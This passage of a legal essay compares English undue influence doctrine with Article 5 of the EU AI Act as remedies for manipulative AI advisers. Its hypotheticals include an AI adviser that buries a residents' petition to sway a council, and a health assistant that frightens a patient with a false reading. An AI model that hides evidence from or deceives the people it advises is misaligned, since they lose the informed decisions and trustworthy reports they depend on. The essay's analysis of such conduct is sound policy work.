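Independent advice may be the weakest part of the analogy. English judges look mainly at an adviser's duties and conflicts of interest, which is why a husband's solicitor can also advise his wife. A second AI company could owe the council complete loyalty and have no connection with the first, yet sell a system built on the same model, with the same slant. The agent in Anthropic's experiment had consistent preferences even when nobody told it what to favour. A human consultant would also add little if they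 put the council's question to a similar system.

For AI, a test of independence would therefore have to cover both whom an adviser serves and how it reached its view. The council could ask which model the second adviser uses and where it gets its facts. That adviser should work from the invoices and the residents' petition, not from the first adviser's briefing. If every competent adviser came to rely on similar systems, companies could hardly ever defeat the presumption. Judges would have to undo many honest decisions or accept advice that wasn't really independent.

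### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU has taken a different approach. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the starting date as 2 February 2025. The Commission issued guidance two days later, which the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as non-binding. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if a company or other organisation supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

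- Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Impaired decision: the technique aims to make people much less able to make an informed decision, or has that effect, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- Significant harm: the result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the town were in the EU and its adviser had buried the residents' petition in the last appendix. The technique condition looks easy to meet, because the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, and the Commission notes in its guidance that a system can learn such techniques from training on human feedback. However, it excludes incidental manipulation if the provider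 took suitable precautions.

To judge whether a decision was impaired, the authorities would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the group it targets. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The members knew none of the residents' objections, so the impairment condition could also be met, unless they would have sold the field anyway.

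The case would probably fail on harm. The Commission focuses mainly on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects. Losing a playing field that the town sold at a fair price is unlikely to be serious enough. Using the same trick to close the last two schools would come closer to the threshold, because the effects on children could last for years.

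The harm condition also permits some plain manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The health assistant that used a false blood pressure reading to frighten a patient into taking his tablets would probably fall outside it for the same reason. Consent can also matter. A language course may use subliminal techniques if it tells students about them and they freely agree.

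Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although the general ban might cover a companion app that exploits it.

National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined too. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high.

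### Requiring harm or presuming abuse

| | Undue influence | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | Trust and a transaction that calls for explanation | Signs of a banned technique |
| Who has to prove the point | The stronger party, once the presumption applies | The authority |
| Is harm necessary? | No, though it usually prompts the claim | Yes, and it must be significant |
| Result | The court undoes the transaction | A fine, and the system is illegal |

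The two rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose councils make 100 unusual deals on the advice of AI systems, 20 of which result from abuse, and somebody challenges them all. If the authorities can prove a banned technique and significant harm in only 5 cases, the other 15 abuses go unpunished, but no honest company suffers. Under a presumption, if the companies can show that the council had good independent advice in 60 of the 80 honest deals and 2 of the abusive ones, the courts would undo 18 abusive deals and 20 honest ones.

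Undoing a deal is much milder than a fine of €140 million, so the presumption is less harsh than these invented figures make it look. An honest company can also protect itself in advance by making sure the council gets independent advice. It makes sense to require proof of harm before punishing anyone, but less than that before giving a town its field back. The presumption also suits hidden influence better, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the technique.

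A clear trigger would make the presumption more workable. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered a couple's joint loan of £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts had weighed the loan as a whole and decided that the bank didn't need to take precautions. The Supreme Court held instead that a bank must follow the steps in *Etridge* whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan pays one partner's debts, because a lender can't be expected to judge the risk in each relationship. A rule for AI advice could similarly require independent advice before any decision that is hard to reverse or that benefits the adviser's supplier, even if nobody suspects the adviser of wrongdoing.
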